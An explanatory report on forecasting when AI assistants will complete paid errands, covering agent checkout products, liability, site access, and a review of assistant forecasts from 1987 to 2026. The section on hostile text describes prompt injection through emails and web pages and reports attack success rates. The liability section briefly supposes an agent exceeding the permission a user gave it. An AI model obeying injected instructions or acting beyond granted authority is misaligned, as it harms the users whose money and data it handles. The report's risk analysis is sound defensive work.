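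On March 24, 2026, six months after the launch, OpenAI wrote that the first version of Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to ...", and that merchants would use their own checkouts while ChatGPT concentrated on helping people find products. Etsy said in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* that it did not see a large volume of sales. Walmart's Daniel Danker said that products sold inside the chat had conversion rates three times lower than those that required a click through to Walmart's site. Customers feared that buying items one at a time would mean receiving five separate boxes.

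Walmart's comparison wasn't an experiment, so the two groups of products may have differed in other ways. Still, neither company blamed the model for misunderstanding requests or choosing badly. The feature lacked a shared basket, and some merchants wanted more control over the sale. Walmart's replacement puts its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, with the customer's Walmart account and basket. Shopify's sends buyers to the merchant's own storefront, according to Digiday's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts*.

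ChatGPT Wallet is OpenAI's second attempt at agent payments, after Instant Checkout. It could work at many more shops than Instant Checkout because it uses their existing checkouts, but far fewer people can use it. OpenAI limits it to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026), while Instant Checkout had been open to free users there 14 months earlier. A forecast that treated the 2025 launch as the start of steady growth in agent payments would have had to be redone.

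### Who pays for a mistake

If an assistant asked to rebook a trip buys a ticket for the wrong Saturday, the traveller would usually be bound by the purchase in the United States. A federal law on electronic signatures lets software form a contract if its action is legally attributable to the person it acts for. Federal law also caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use at $50, but a payment the traveller approved is authorised. The cap's application is much less settled when the user gave an agent general permission and the agent exceeded it. Card networks also let customers dispute some purchases, such as those of defective goods, but a valid ticket for the wrong day is not obviously defective.

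European rules leave the traveller in much the same position. Banks must refund unauthorised payments but not those the customer consented to. The 14-day right to withdraw from an online purchase does not cover flights. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a wasted fare. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

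Websites' terms add to the traveller's risk. United's terms bind both the person an agent acts for and whoever runs the agent when it uses the site. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning has a similar effect, since it makes the user the one who enters the site. The court was aware of this, and it read the anti-hacking law narrowly partly because a broader reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

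A company could choose to cover the loss. In the earlier example, a wrong booking cost $200 and unattended use required a 95.2% success rate. If the assistant's provider refunded $180 of each loss, the traveller would need a success rate of only 66.7%. But even at 95.2%, refunds would cost the provider about $8.64 per errand. A provider that charged $1 per errand to fund refunds would break even only above 99.4%. Providers are therefore more likely to offer general refunds once their assistants are dependable than to use refunds to make up for unreliability.

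### Hostile text, private data and waiting

The flight assistant reads the user's inbox, so a stranger can email it instructions, and it may follow them. Web pages can contain such instructions too. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI's system card for Operator reported in January 2025 that the model followed such instructions in 23% of 31 test scenarios, without the separate monitor that looks for attacks. Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for its browser agent with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The tests were different, so the two figures don't measure improvement, and newer models may do better than either.

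Even if only 1% of attacks succeed, a provider may keep asking for confirmation long after most individual users would be happy to do without it, because small risks add up across many users. Suppose that an assistant encounters hostile text in one errand in a thousand and that 1% of those attacks succeed. A traveller's risk is then one in 100,000 per errand. OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If 1% of them delegated one errand a week, attackers would divert about 120 errands every week, and they would try harder once the attacks became profitable.

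Amazon and Meta also disagree about Muse's access to private data. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta replies that Muse can use the details from secure storage without seeing them, and that a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends online. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* gives both accounts but no independent test. Campbell (2026), in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, notes that JPMorgan Chase also blocks agents. An assistant that lost its connection while paying with a Chase card could not check the account to see whether the payment had gone through.

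A phone's operating system also limits what an assistant can do, because it keeps each app's data separate. An assistant can read the airline's app only through an interface that the phone's maker and the airline provide. Letting users choose their AI model does not remove this limit. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) also includes a report that Apple's iOS 27 would let users choose outside AI services for functions such as writing tools, but helping to write an email requires much less access than changing a booking in another app.

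An assistant's slowness can deter users even when nothing else prevents its use. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports times from under 10 seconds to 21 minutes in a flight-search test. This is one journalist's experience, but a 21-minute search would take up most of the 30 minutes that the sample forecasting question allows for the whole errand.

### What people hand over

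Studies of agents in use suggest that people delegate often but keep control of the important steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or work with agents and added 20 case studies. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. These are mostly business systems, the respondents weren't a random sample, and a step in the survey may be smaller than one of the ten in the flight errand. In Anthropic's study of its own customers, described earlier, less than 1% of the actions appeared irreversible, which is consistent with people keeping control of the important steps.

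*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers consumers more directly. It drew on hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and Perplexity took part in the research. Productivity and learning made up 57% of requests to the agent. The two largest subtopics, courses and shopping for goods, together made up 22%. Shopping is therefore already a common request, but asking an agent to compare shoes is a much smaller commitment than letting it pay for them. Early users of an AI browser are also unlikely to resemble the average traveller.

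Completed purchases by agents are very rare where a company has counted them. Campbell cites Uber's figures for one week, in which agents placed 500 food orders and booked four rides out of 320 million trips and deliveries, or about one in 635,000. That share would have to double almost 15 times to reach the 5% that the earlier definition of "widely used" requires of an airline. Uber may have missed agents that did not identify themselves. United has also detected relatively few bookings by agents, so it gave up little business by banning them.

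### Putting the gates into a forecast

One way to include the gates is to give each a probability, assuming that the assistant works and that the earlier gates in the list are open. These numbers for the end of 2028 are illustrative and apply to unattended use:

| Gate | Observable sign that it has opened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Site access | An airline publishes terms that let customers' own agents change bookings | 0.70 |
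| Payment authority | A wallet pays within limits set in advance, without a check for each purchase | 0.80 |
| Hostile content | A provider lets its assistant act on emails and web pages without confirmation | 0.90 |
| Data and permissions | An assistant on an ordinary phone can use the inbox and the airline account | 0.95 |

The combined probability of the outside conditions is 0.48. The earlier example gave a 0.335 chance that the components would be ready and integrated by then, so the chance that the assistant is also usable is 0.16. If the traveller approves the payment herself, the second and third conditions are already largely met, and the combined probability of the conditions rises to about 0.67.

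Liability has no row because the 95.2% threshold already assumes that the traveller bears the loss. If a provider promises in writing to refund travellers for its assistant's mistakes, the forecaster should lower the required success rate. Price and delay have no row either, because the sample question sets limits on both. The forecaster should look for an independent test in which an assistant stays within those limits.

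The first probability depends on which airline issued the ticket. A published test of 200 bookings needs only one airline that admits outside agents, but that doesn't help a traveller with a United ticket unless the airline is United. If United has only a 0.20 chance of admitting them by the end of 2028, the estimate for her falls from 0.16 to 0.05.

The alternative is to add a lag taken from a comparable service. Budgeting apps are a good comparison because, like assistants, they access accounts on the customer's behalf, and banks resisted them. The EU adopted a law in 2015 requiring banks to give licensed services access, and the technical rules took effect in September 2019. In the United States, Congress gave consumers a right to their financial data in 2010, but the regulator did not issue a final rule until October 2024. Millions of Americans used the apps in the meantime, often by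 sharing their bank passwords. The legal delay was therefore much longer than the delay before people began using the apps, and a forecaster should decide which delay the question is about.

The effect of a lag also depends on when it starts. Assume a four-year lag and the earlier median date of August 2029 for a working assistant. If the lag began when Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, it ends in November 2029 and adds only three months. If airlines negotiate seriously only once a working assistant exists, the date moves to August 2033. A forecaster should use either a probability or a lag for any one gate, because using both counts the same delay twice.

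### Whether better models open the gates

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and the spread of those products. They argue that the pace depends on institutions, because products spread as people and organisations change how they work. They compare AI to electric power. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences.

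There is a good case that assistants will face less delay than electrification did. Electrification required new factories, whereas an agent that can read a screen can use existing websites, and ChatGPT Wallet uses existing checkouts. Adoption can also be fast. Muse became the most popular free app in Apple's US store within a week of its launch. On this view, restrictions on agents are mostly a reaction to their unreliability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave this view some support in April 2026 when he complained that shopping agents often got prices wrong and said that Amazon was talking to their developers about improving them.

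The record since 2025 fits neither view completely. The card networks joined OpenAI's wallet while agent purchases were still rare, so institutions do not always wait for decades. These networks earn money from card payments whether a person or an agent makes them. Amazon sells advertising shown to people who look at its pages, and United wants to deal with its customers directly, so both could lose from an agent that works perfectly. Better models should help with hostile content and delay, and banks may then allow payments in advance, but United would have no new reason to let an agent come between it and its customers. That could change if travellers began choosing airlines by whether their assistants could book with them. The first sign would probably be a large airline reporting bookings lost to a competitor more open to assistants.

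## How forecasts of software assistants from 1987 to 2022 fared

Forecasters have predicted software assistants since at least 1987. None of the forecasts up to 2022 was about moving a flight by a day, so the four milestones must be applied to the errand each forecaster described.

### Apple's butler

In 1987 Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, showed an education conference a film about an imagined tablet computer called the Knowledge Navigator. In the film, an on-screen assistant, a butler in a bow tie, tells a professor who has called, finds research on deforestation in the Amazon and connects him to a colleague by video. In a book published that year, Sculley wrote that he expected such a machine early in the twenty-first century.

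The film combined a touch-screen tablet, networked libraries, video calls, speech recognition and a software agent. The hardware arrived roughly on time. Details in the film set it in September 2011, and Apple built its voice assistant Siri into the iPhone the following month. But language understanding was still missing. The film's butler holds a conversation, while reviewers of the 2011 Siri complained that it needed stiffly worded commands.

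The film does not count as "shown" either, because no working assistant appeared in it. Apple's contractors made it in about six weeks for $60,000. The professor in the film also buys nothing, so treating it as a prediction of an integrated assistant means adding transactions that Apple never depicted.

### The agent boom of the 1990s

By the mid-1990s, companies were selling "intelligent agents" and analysts were forecasting their sales. *Software agents* (Nwana, 1996) collected some of the claims. Christine Guilfoyle, co-author of a report for the British market research company Ovum, wrote in 1995 that within ten years agents would affect most new IT development and "many consumer products will contain embedded agent-based systems". Ovum's figures implied that sales in the United States and Europe would grow from $476 million in 1995 to at least $3.9 billion by 2000.

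It is hard to say whether Guilfoyle was right, because a spam filter in a 2005 email program may or may not count as an embedded agent. The sales figures have the same problem. Another forecast of the period put the world agent market at $37 million in 1994. The two estimates of current sales, one year apart, differed almost 13-fold, probably because the analysts were counting different products. Nwana noticed vendors renaming disk compressors "compression agents", and the sales forecast could have come true if such products were counted.

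The analyst Peter Janca made a bolder claim in 1995. Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, quotes his prediction that agents would be "pervasive in every market by the year 2000". Janca also reported the views of a Delphi panel, a group of experts who answer the same questions separately. Hermans, in *Intelligent Software Agents on the Internet*, a Dutch thesis that First Monday published in 1997, lists several of the panel's forecasts:

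- By 1997, about a quarter of PC users would find agents personally helpful.
- By around 2000, a quarter would trust an agent to find products for them, and might even let it buy some.
- By 1999 or 2000, about a tenth would regard security, privacy and ease of use as solved problems.
- Over ten years, a quarter would let an agent anticipate their needs, choose products and pay.

The last forecast was that agents would be "widely used" and almost completely autonomous, and it was wrong by at least two decades. In 2026, purchases by agents were still very rare wherever a company had counted them. Some panel members disagreed at the time and said users would never let an agent buy for them. A single summary figure for the panel would have hidden this disagreement.

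The forecasters could point to working systems. Nwana describes one at Carnegie Mellon University that researchers had demonstrated in 1995. It arranged a visitor's schedule by looking up the visitor's interests, finding suitable staff, checking their free times through their calendar programs or by email, and booking rooms. A human organiser could confirm or correct its suggestions. The system used several services, but they all belonged to one university, and the task involved no payments.

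Agents that worked across organisations needed a common language, and General Magic's Telescript was one candidate. Elon University's collection of early internet predictions includes a 1995 *BusinessWeek* article in which a Telescript agent could find the best mortgage and order the application form. AT&T closed PersonaLink, the first service built on Telescript, in 1996. Around 1999, *Intelligent agents from theory to practice*, an article about the standards body FIPA, called use of the technology "severely limited" and suggested the lack of shared standards as a reason. A standards body would be inclined to favour that explanation, and better standards would not have helped software that could barely understand a request.

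Nwana, who worked on agents at the telephone company BT, made more modest forecasts. He expected mail filters and calendar programs in the short term, and within three to five years a partly commercial web on which agents did "restricted buying and selling". Filters and web shopping arrived, and arguably so did buying by agents, because eBay's software would bid for a user up to a limit the user had set. He also warned that most systems were still demonstrators and that turning them into usable applications would raise problems nobody had foreseen. He said only that agents that could learn and negotiate were "more than seven years" away.

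### Simulated salespeople and a labelled web

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 most routine purchases and travel reservations would take place between a person and a simulated personality. For 2019 he expected a simulated person in the vast majority of transactions. Neither prediction came true. Kurzweil was right that software would replace the clerk in many of these transactions, but it did so through ordinary web forms, which many travellers were using to book by 2009. A forecaster should therefore ask whether something simpler could do enough of an assistant's job to reduce the demand for one.

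The grade for Kurzweil's predictions depends heavily on the grader. In 2010 he judged 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) entirely or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book, they rated a little over 40% as true or weakly true. In a second exercise, volunteers rated more than half of the predictions for 2019 as false. The sets of predictions were not identical, but the gap is a good reason to have someone other than the forecaster score a forecast.

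In 2001, Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila described a more detailed errand in *The Semantic Web*, in which a brother and sister need to arrange physical therapy for their mother. The sister's agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated nearby clinics that the insurance covers, and matches appointments with the family's calendars. The brother dislikes the first plan because of the traffic, so his agent searches again with stricter limits.

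The agents in this scenario do not need to understand ordinary web pages. Clinics and insurers would label their data in a form that software could read, with shared definitions of terms such as "appointment". The article gave no date, only the promise that the web would evolve in this direction. In 2003, Catherine Marshall and Frank Shipman objected that systems built on such definitions were hard to extend across different subjects. Hendler himself returned to the question in a 2007 editorial called *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*

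The missing part was mainly work that other people had to do. A clinic, for example, would have had to pay to label its data long before enough patients had agents to make it worthwhile. Labels spread more widely after 2011, when the large search engines agreed on a common set and used them to improve how sites appeared in search results. But these labels mostly described things like recipes and opening hours, and did not let an agent book anything. Today's agents can read unlabelled pages, but they still need the clinic to give them access.

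### CALO, an attempt to assemble the parts

Most of these forecasts assumed that someone would eventually combine the components. Between 2003 and 2008, the US defence research agency DARPA funded an attempt to do this, called CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). More than 300 researchers from 25 universities and companies worked on it, and the research institute SRI International was responsible for combining their work into one assistant.

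CALO had six jobs:

- organising the user's email, files and contacts by project
- preparing documents such as slides
- recording meetings and noting who had agreed to do what
- carrying out routine tasks, including travel authorisations
- scheduling according to the user's preferences
- finding people and services to help with a task

It was also meant to learn these jobs from its user rather than have programmers specify everything. It could, for example, learn a new procedure by watching someone do it.

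Each year, after a user had worked with CALO for some time, evaluators gave it 153 questions that an administrative assistant might face. Most tested what it had learned about the user's life. The evaluators measured the improvement since the previous year and tried to separate what CALO had learned by itself from what its developers had built in.

CALO's question-answering test measured learning well but was a poor guide to when an assistant would be practical. CALO could have improved every year and still made too many mistakes for anyone to rely on it. Answering questions about a user's work also mostly takes retrieval and understanding, so a high score would not have shown that CALO could change a booking at another company.

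The researchers published more than 500 papers in the first four years, and the assistant's components had many uses. The US Army added some of them to a command system that it sent to Iraq in 2010. Spin-off companies made a calendar app, a travel guide and a service that selected web articles. No company sold the complete assistant to the public, although the project had money, a deadline and a lead integrator.

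CALO tried to connect the parts of an assistant without producing a product. This suggests that assistants were late for reasons beyond a lack of attempts, and that the integration lag can be very long if the components are not good enough when the work begins. It does not prove that assembly was impossible, because CALO was a research programme and its components were weak by later standards.

### Siri from 2010 to 2022

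Siri is CALO's best-known descendant, although its first prototype came from a separate project between SRI and a Swiss university. Adam Cheyer, one of Siri's founders, had worked on CALO. Siri kept the idea of a single place to make requests in ordinary language, and it passed each request to a suitable internet service. It dropped most of CALO's other features, including meeting transcripts, the detailed model of the user's projects, and the ability to learn procedures by observation.

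The first version of Siri, a 2010 iPhone app, could reserve a restaurant table or order a taxi through partner companies. Apple then bought the company that made it and released a new version with the iPhone 4S in October 2011. The new version worked with the phone's calendar and messages, but it no longer offered several of the partner services, and outside developers could not connect their own services. Apple restored restaurant reservations in 2012. An ability can therefore pass the "released" milestone and later disappear, so a forecaster should check that it is still available.

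In 2016 Apple opened Siri to some outside apps, including ones for messaging, payments and ordering rides. Siri now had a narrow version of all four components, since it could interpret a command, look up a fact, send a message and make a payment. Although the components were all in one product, on the same phone and controlled by one company, Siri could not combine them to handle a new errand. For example, it could send a hotel a message that the user dictated, but it could not work out from a changed flight that the hotel needed to be told.

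Later versions of Siri added follow-up questions and more kinds of app, but in 2022 it still mostly matched requests to functions that programmers had prepared. Apple promised in 2024 that Siri would act across apps. Simple commands were a success, and Apple said in January 2018 that people were actively using Siri on more than half a billion devices. A 2010 prediction that voice assistants would be common within ten years would therefore have been right about simple tasks such as setting timers and making phone calls, but not about running errands.

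### Two forecasts from 2016

Scientific American's *Open AI Ecosystem Portends a Personal Assistant for Everyone* (2016) is the clearest example of forecasting an integrated assistant from the state of its components. The article, part of the World Economic Forum's list of the year's top ten emerging technologies, predicted that "soon—maybe even this year" most people would be able to afford a digital personal assistant for the price of a few coffees a month.

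Scientific American acknowledged that Siri and its competitors often failed to understand requests, but argued that several technologies had "linked together". Companies had already demonstrated some of the abilities. Microsoft Research had a system that knew when its user was too busy for a call and scheduled meetings at times the user would probably choose. Angel.ai searched for flights from requests in plain English. Scientific American also identified context, such as knowing who matters to the user, as the missing ingredient that was now becoming available.

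Both examples were real, but neither changed a booking or paid for one. They also came from different companies, and the article did not say who would combine them or how long that would take. The Carnegie Mellon system that Nwana described was arranging meetings by 1995, so automatic scheduling had been "shown" for 21 years without leading to an assistant for everyone. The forecast made no allowance for integration lag. It failed by its own date and would have failed even with several more years.

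A more careful forecast came the same year from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. One was to match human operators at telephone banking, including odd jobs such as helping to order a replacement card, without annoying customers more than the operators do. The median answer was about eight years, or roughly 2024. Each researcher answered only a few of these questions, so this median comes from a small group.

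In the survey, a task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year. That standard is close to "shown" and much weaker than "widely used", but even by it the forecast now looks too early. In the simulated bank of τ³-bench, the best agents still complete fewer than 40% of the tasks. Those tasks may be harder than ordinary calls, and no published test compares a voice agent with real bank staff. Commonwealth Bank of Australia's experience also suggests the forecast was too early. In 2025 the bank said a voice bot would replace 45 call-centre jobs, then reversed the decision.

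### When people did the work

Two products of the period seemed to do what the 2016 article had promised. In August 2015, Facebook began testing M, an assistant inside its Messenger app that could buy gifts, book restaurants and arrange travel. Facebook's contractors handled whatever the software could not. *Wired*, citing a person familiar with the project, reported that software never handled more than 30% of the work. Facebook closed M in January 2018 after offering it only to a small group in California.

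Google's Duplex did a much narrower job, telephoning businesses to make appointments. Google played recordings of two calls on stage in May 2018, and reporters answered test calls the next month. A year later, Google told the *New York Times* that people placed about 25% of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of the calls that the software began. People were therefore involved in about 36% of all calls (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15).

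Human help is a sensible way to launch a product and collect training examples, but it can mislead a forecaster. Someone watching M book a trip would see every step completed, even if employees did some of them. The earlier test for "shown" should therefore also require that no employee takes part in the errand. A company's reported rate of human intervention is also a better measure of progress than a demonstration. If Google's 36% had fallen to 5% by 2022, that would have been strong evidence of dependability, but Google did not publish a series of such figures.

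### The forecasts scored

The table compares what each forecaster expected with what had happened by the forecast's target date. The Semantic Web forecast had no target date, so the table uses the end of 2022.

| Forecast | Due | Milestone expected | Result | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Navigator (1987) | Early 2000s | Released | Tablets and narrow commands, but no butler | Understanding |
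| Guilfoyle (1995): agents in many consumer products | 2005 | Widely used | Cannot be scored | A definition of "agent" |
| Janca's panel (1995): a quarter of users let agents choose and buy | About 2005 | Widely used | Missed | Understanding, shared standards and trust |
| Kurzweil (1999): most bookings through a simulated person | 2009 | Widely used | Missed; people used web forms | Understanding, and a reason to prefer it to a form |
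| Semantic Web (2001): agents arrange medical care | None | Released | Not reached | Labelled data from clinics and insurers |
| Scientific American (2016): an affordable assistant for most people | 2016 or soon after | Released | Missed | Understanding, and a way to combine the parts |
| Grace and colleagues (2016): phone banking | About 2024 | Shown | Probably missed | Reliability across unusual requests |

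Understanding appears in four of the seven rows. Several forecasters treated it as nearly solved because software could already recognise speech or handle simple requests. A forecaster who waited for the slowest component would have avoided most of these errors, but only if they had judged understanding by how well software handled unexpected requests.

Products give a rough idea of how long each milestone takes after the first:

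| Errand | Shown | Released | Dependable | Widely used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple voice commands (Siri) | 2010 | Same year | No independent test | Within 8 years |
| Booking by telephone (Duplex) | June 2018 | About 1 year later | Not established after 4½ years | No evidence after 4½ years |
| Buying cinema tickets online (Duplex on the Web) | May 2019 | 6 months later | Not established | No; Google withdrew it in December 2022 |
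| Open-ended errands (Facebook M) | Only with human help | Never | Never | Never |

Release followed quickly when a company had built a narrow product and controlled the launch. The later milestones took far longer, and most of their entries are censored, meaning that the record stops before the event happened and gives only a minimum lag. Duplex's lag to dependability, for instance, was more than four and a half years. A forecaster who dropped the censored entries and averaged the completed lags would get an estimate that was much too short.

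Use can also be low after release for reasons other than reliability. In 2018 *The Information* reported that only about 2% of people with Amazon's Alexa devices had bought something by voice that year, though Amazon disputed the figure. If it was roughly right, most customers could buy things by voice but chose not to.

### What studies of technology forecasts say

Seven forecasts about one technology cannot show which methods work best, but larger studies can help. In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and colleagues scored past forecasts of many technologies and tested whether nine attributes were related to accuracy. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts made with quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than ones based on judgment, and short-range forecasts were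 more accurate than long-range ones.

A larger share of the events that experts predicted eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. For assistants, this suggests asking specialists which abilities are achievable and using measured trends to estimate when they will arrive. But the difference may partly reflect what was being forecast. Forecasters can extend a trend only for something that people already measure, such as processor speed, and such things may be easier to predict than a new kind of product. Nobody in 1995 or 2016 had success rates for whole assistants measured over time.

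Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, and that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than average. Richard Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Judges considered fewer than half of the forecasts correct, but about 80% of those about computers and communications.

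The record of assistants looks much worse than that. Assistants may be unusually hard to predict because they need many parts and the cooperation of other companies. The list may also be biased towards famous failures. People remember the Knowledge Navigator and the promise of an assistant "this year" because they make good stories, and forget Nwana's correct forecast that mail filters were coming. The failure rate in such a list is a poor estimate of the chance that the next forecast will be wrong.

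Such lists also omit sceptics' mistakes. Critics of Apple's film said no software would match the butler even in the distant future, yet assistants in 2026 can hold a conversation and search the research literature. A fairer test would be to choose a set of documents before looking at the outcomes, extract every dated claim, optimistic or pessimistic, and have independent judges score each claim. Hermans's thesis would be a good place to start, because it gives dates for dozens of developments, including some now forgotten.

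## How forecasts made since 2023 have fared

Forecasters before 2023 mostly misjudged how well software would understand unexpected requests. That ability improved quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon predicted that general assistants would arrive within one to five years. Some of those predictions are now due, but others run until 2028 or later and can't be judged yet.

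### OpenAI's promises for 2025

The best-known prediction came from OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce (Altman, 2025). Because he wrote "may", a year without such agents would not have contradicted the forecast. A month later he described an imaginary software-engineering agent that would need a lot of supervision and be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others".

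Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was less guarded. Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "no question" that ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations.

Weil's forecast came true by the "released" standard but not by the "dependable" one. Two days after he spoke, OpenAI launched Operator as a research preview. Axios' *AI+* (2025) said the demonstrations offered only slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order groceries. ChatGPT agent followed in July. Its launch page showed it booking a trip on Expedia, and it could complete purchases once the user confirmed them.

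A year after Altman's prediction, the computer scientist Cal Newport judged in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that the promises had failed. He argued that nobody had built the equivalent of a coding agent for other kinds of work, and that the general products fell far short. In his example, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website. The action component failed on a kind of control that many booking sites use. One example does not give a failure rate, but low use of these agents fits Newport's view.

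Newport also quotes Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, who said the technology would never deliver what the companies promised. The evidence for that stronger claim is much weaker. Agents built on language models raised the best score on OSWorld, the test of short computer tasks, from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Coding agents as counter-evidence

Coding agents are the best evidence against Newport. He writes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become good at programming in "previous years", which would make them background to the 2025 predictions. But Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI launched its Codex agent that May, so their success belongs in the score for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes a statement that by September, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate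 of over $500 million a year and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

It is less clear whether these agents changed what companies produced in 2025. The AI Futures Project cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median respondent thought AI had doubled their coding speed. Unlike the trial, which measured time, the survey relied on the opinions of the developer's own employees, but it covered newer tools. Altman's forecast was therefore right that useful agents would arrive in programming but wrong about most other work, and its claim about output is unproven.

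Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, explained the difference in Axios' *AI+* (2026) by calling coding "the perfect workflow" for agents and other office work ten times messier. Code is text, comes in separate pieces, and gives programmers quick feedback. Users can therefore accept a lower success rate, as the earlier example of testing and discarding code showed. The success of coding agents strongly suggests that agents can do long jobs, but it is weak evidence that they will soon pay for flights unattended.

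### Products and what held them back

Apple took 27 months to deliver the version of Siri it presented in June 2024, which would use personal information and act across apps. In the presentation, a woman asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri combined details from an email with live flight data. Apple advertised the feature with that autumn's iPhones but postponed it in March 2025. Bloomberg reported that the head of the Siri team had told staff the feature worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. In the flight example, supervised use was worthwhile above a success rate of 73.3% and unattended use above 95.2%, so the reported rates might have justified an assistant that asks first, but not one that acts alone.

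Apple later chose Google's Gemini models to power Siri, and in September 2026 it released the new version, Siri AI, on devices that support its AI features. Siri AI can use what is on the screen and carry out tasks that involve several apps. Apple makes the phone, the operating system and many of the apps, so a lack of access to other companies' websites can't explain most of the delay. The likelier causes are a weak language model and the difficulty of making the whole system reliable.

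Amazon took about as long. It demonstrated a version of Alexa based on a language model in September 2023, announced Alexa+ in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in the United States a year later. Alexa+ can reserve a table or order a ride, mainly through companies that have agreed to connect their services, so what it can do depends on those companies as well as on the model.

Two start-ups released devices much faster, with worse results. Humane began selling the AI Pin, a small wearable computer without an ordinary screen, in April 2024 for $699 plus a monthly fee. Reviewers complained of slow and wrong answers. In February 2025 the computer maker HP bought most of the company's assets, and Humane switched off the service the pins needed. The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld device, also came out in April 2024. Rabbit said its "large action model" would learn to operate apps as people do,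 but at launch the device worked with only four outside services. Both products count as "released" because anyone could buy them, but neither came close to "dependable".

The personal agents of 2026 have run into different problems. OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people run on their own computers, appeared in November 2025 and became popular early in 2026. It can read messages and files and act on them, which exposes it to hostile instructions from strangers. As described earlier, Amazon's blocking holds back Meta's Muse, and the need to approve every purchase holds back ChatGPT Wallet.

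| Product | Launched or announced | Stage in December 2026 | Main thing that held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humane AI Pin | April 2024 | Released, then withdrawn | Understanding and speed |
| Rabbit R1 | April 2024 | Released | Action, with few services at launch |
| Siri across apps | Announced June 2024 | Released after 27 months | Understanding, and reliability of the whole |
| Operator and ChatGPT agent | January and July 2025 | Released for supervised use | Action on unfamiliar websites |
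| Alexa+ | Announced February 2025 | Released | Reliability, and agreements with partners |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | Released | Hostile content |
| Muse | September 2026 | Released | Site access |
| ChatGPT Wallet | November 2026 | Released to some US subscribers | Payment authority |

The stages in the table refer to each product's own errands, not to the flight errand. Components failed in the older products, while the main obstacles for the late-2026 products are deployment gates. We would expect this pattern if components had improved, but there has also been less time to find faults in the newest products.

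Some people may also prefer not to delegate a task that software could do. Small's *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* reports that in 2026 Altman described letting AI answer his emails and workplace messages, then giving it up because he found that he valued real contact with people. A hotel clerk probably doesn't mind who wrote a message about a late arrival, so this preference matters less for the flight errand than for personal letters.

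### Forecasts that are not yet due

Bill Gates wrote in November 2023 that the way people use computers would change completely within five years. He predicted that anyone online "will be able to have" an AI assistant, which is the "released" milestone. The title of Taylor (2023), *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant*, overstates his forecast, because everyone having one is the "widely used" milestone. Taylor reports that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, did predict two months earlier that everyone would have an assistant within five years.

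Gates's examples included booking restaurants, ordering flowers for a friend after surgery, and agreeing on a date with another person's agent. He acknowledged that some parts were missing, and Tech4Gamers' *Bill Gates Reckons AI Agents Will Be The Next Big Tech Revolution* lists a standard way for agents to communicate and a database for them to consult. The lack of a common language had also held back the agents of the 1990s. VentureBeat pointed out that Gates had a financial interest in personal AI when he made the forecast, which is a reason to look for independent evidence. Almost two years of the forecast period remain. Most people online can already use a chatbot, but they can't yet use an assistant that can pay across many shops.

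The next forecast to come due is from Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications. In January 2026 she told Axios that within a year, assistants would work constantly in the background and people would trust them to make decisions and act. Constant background work was a modest extension of Pulse, a daily briefing OpenAI already offered that ran without being asked. For people to trust assistants to decide and act, the assistants must be dependable when unattended. With a few weeks left, OpenAI's own wallet doesn't allow unattended purchases, so the forecast will almost certainly fail for errands that involve money.

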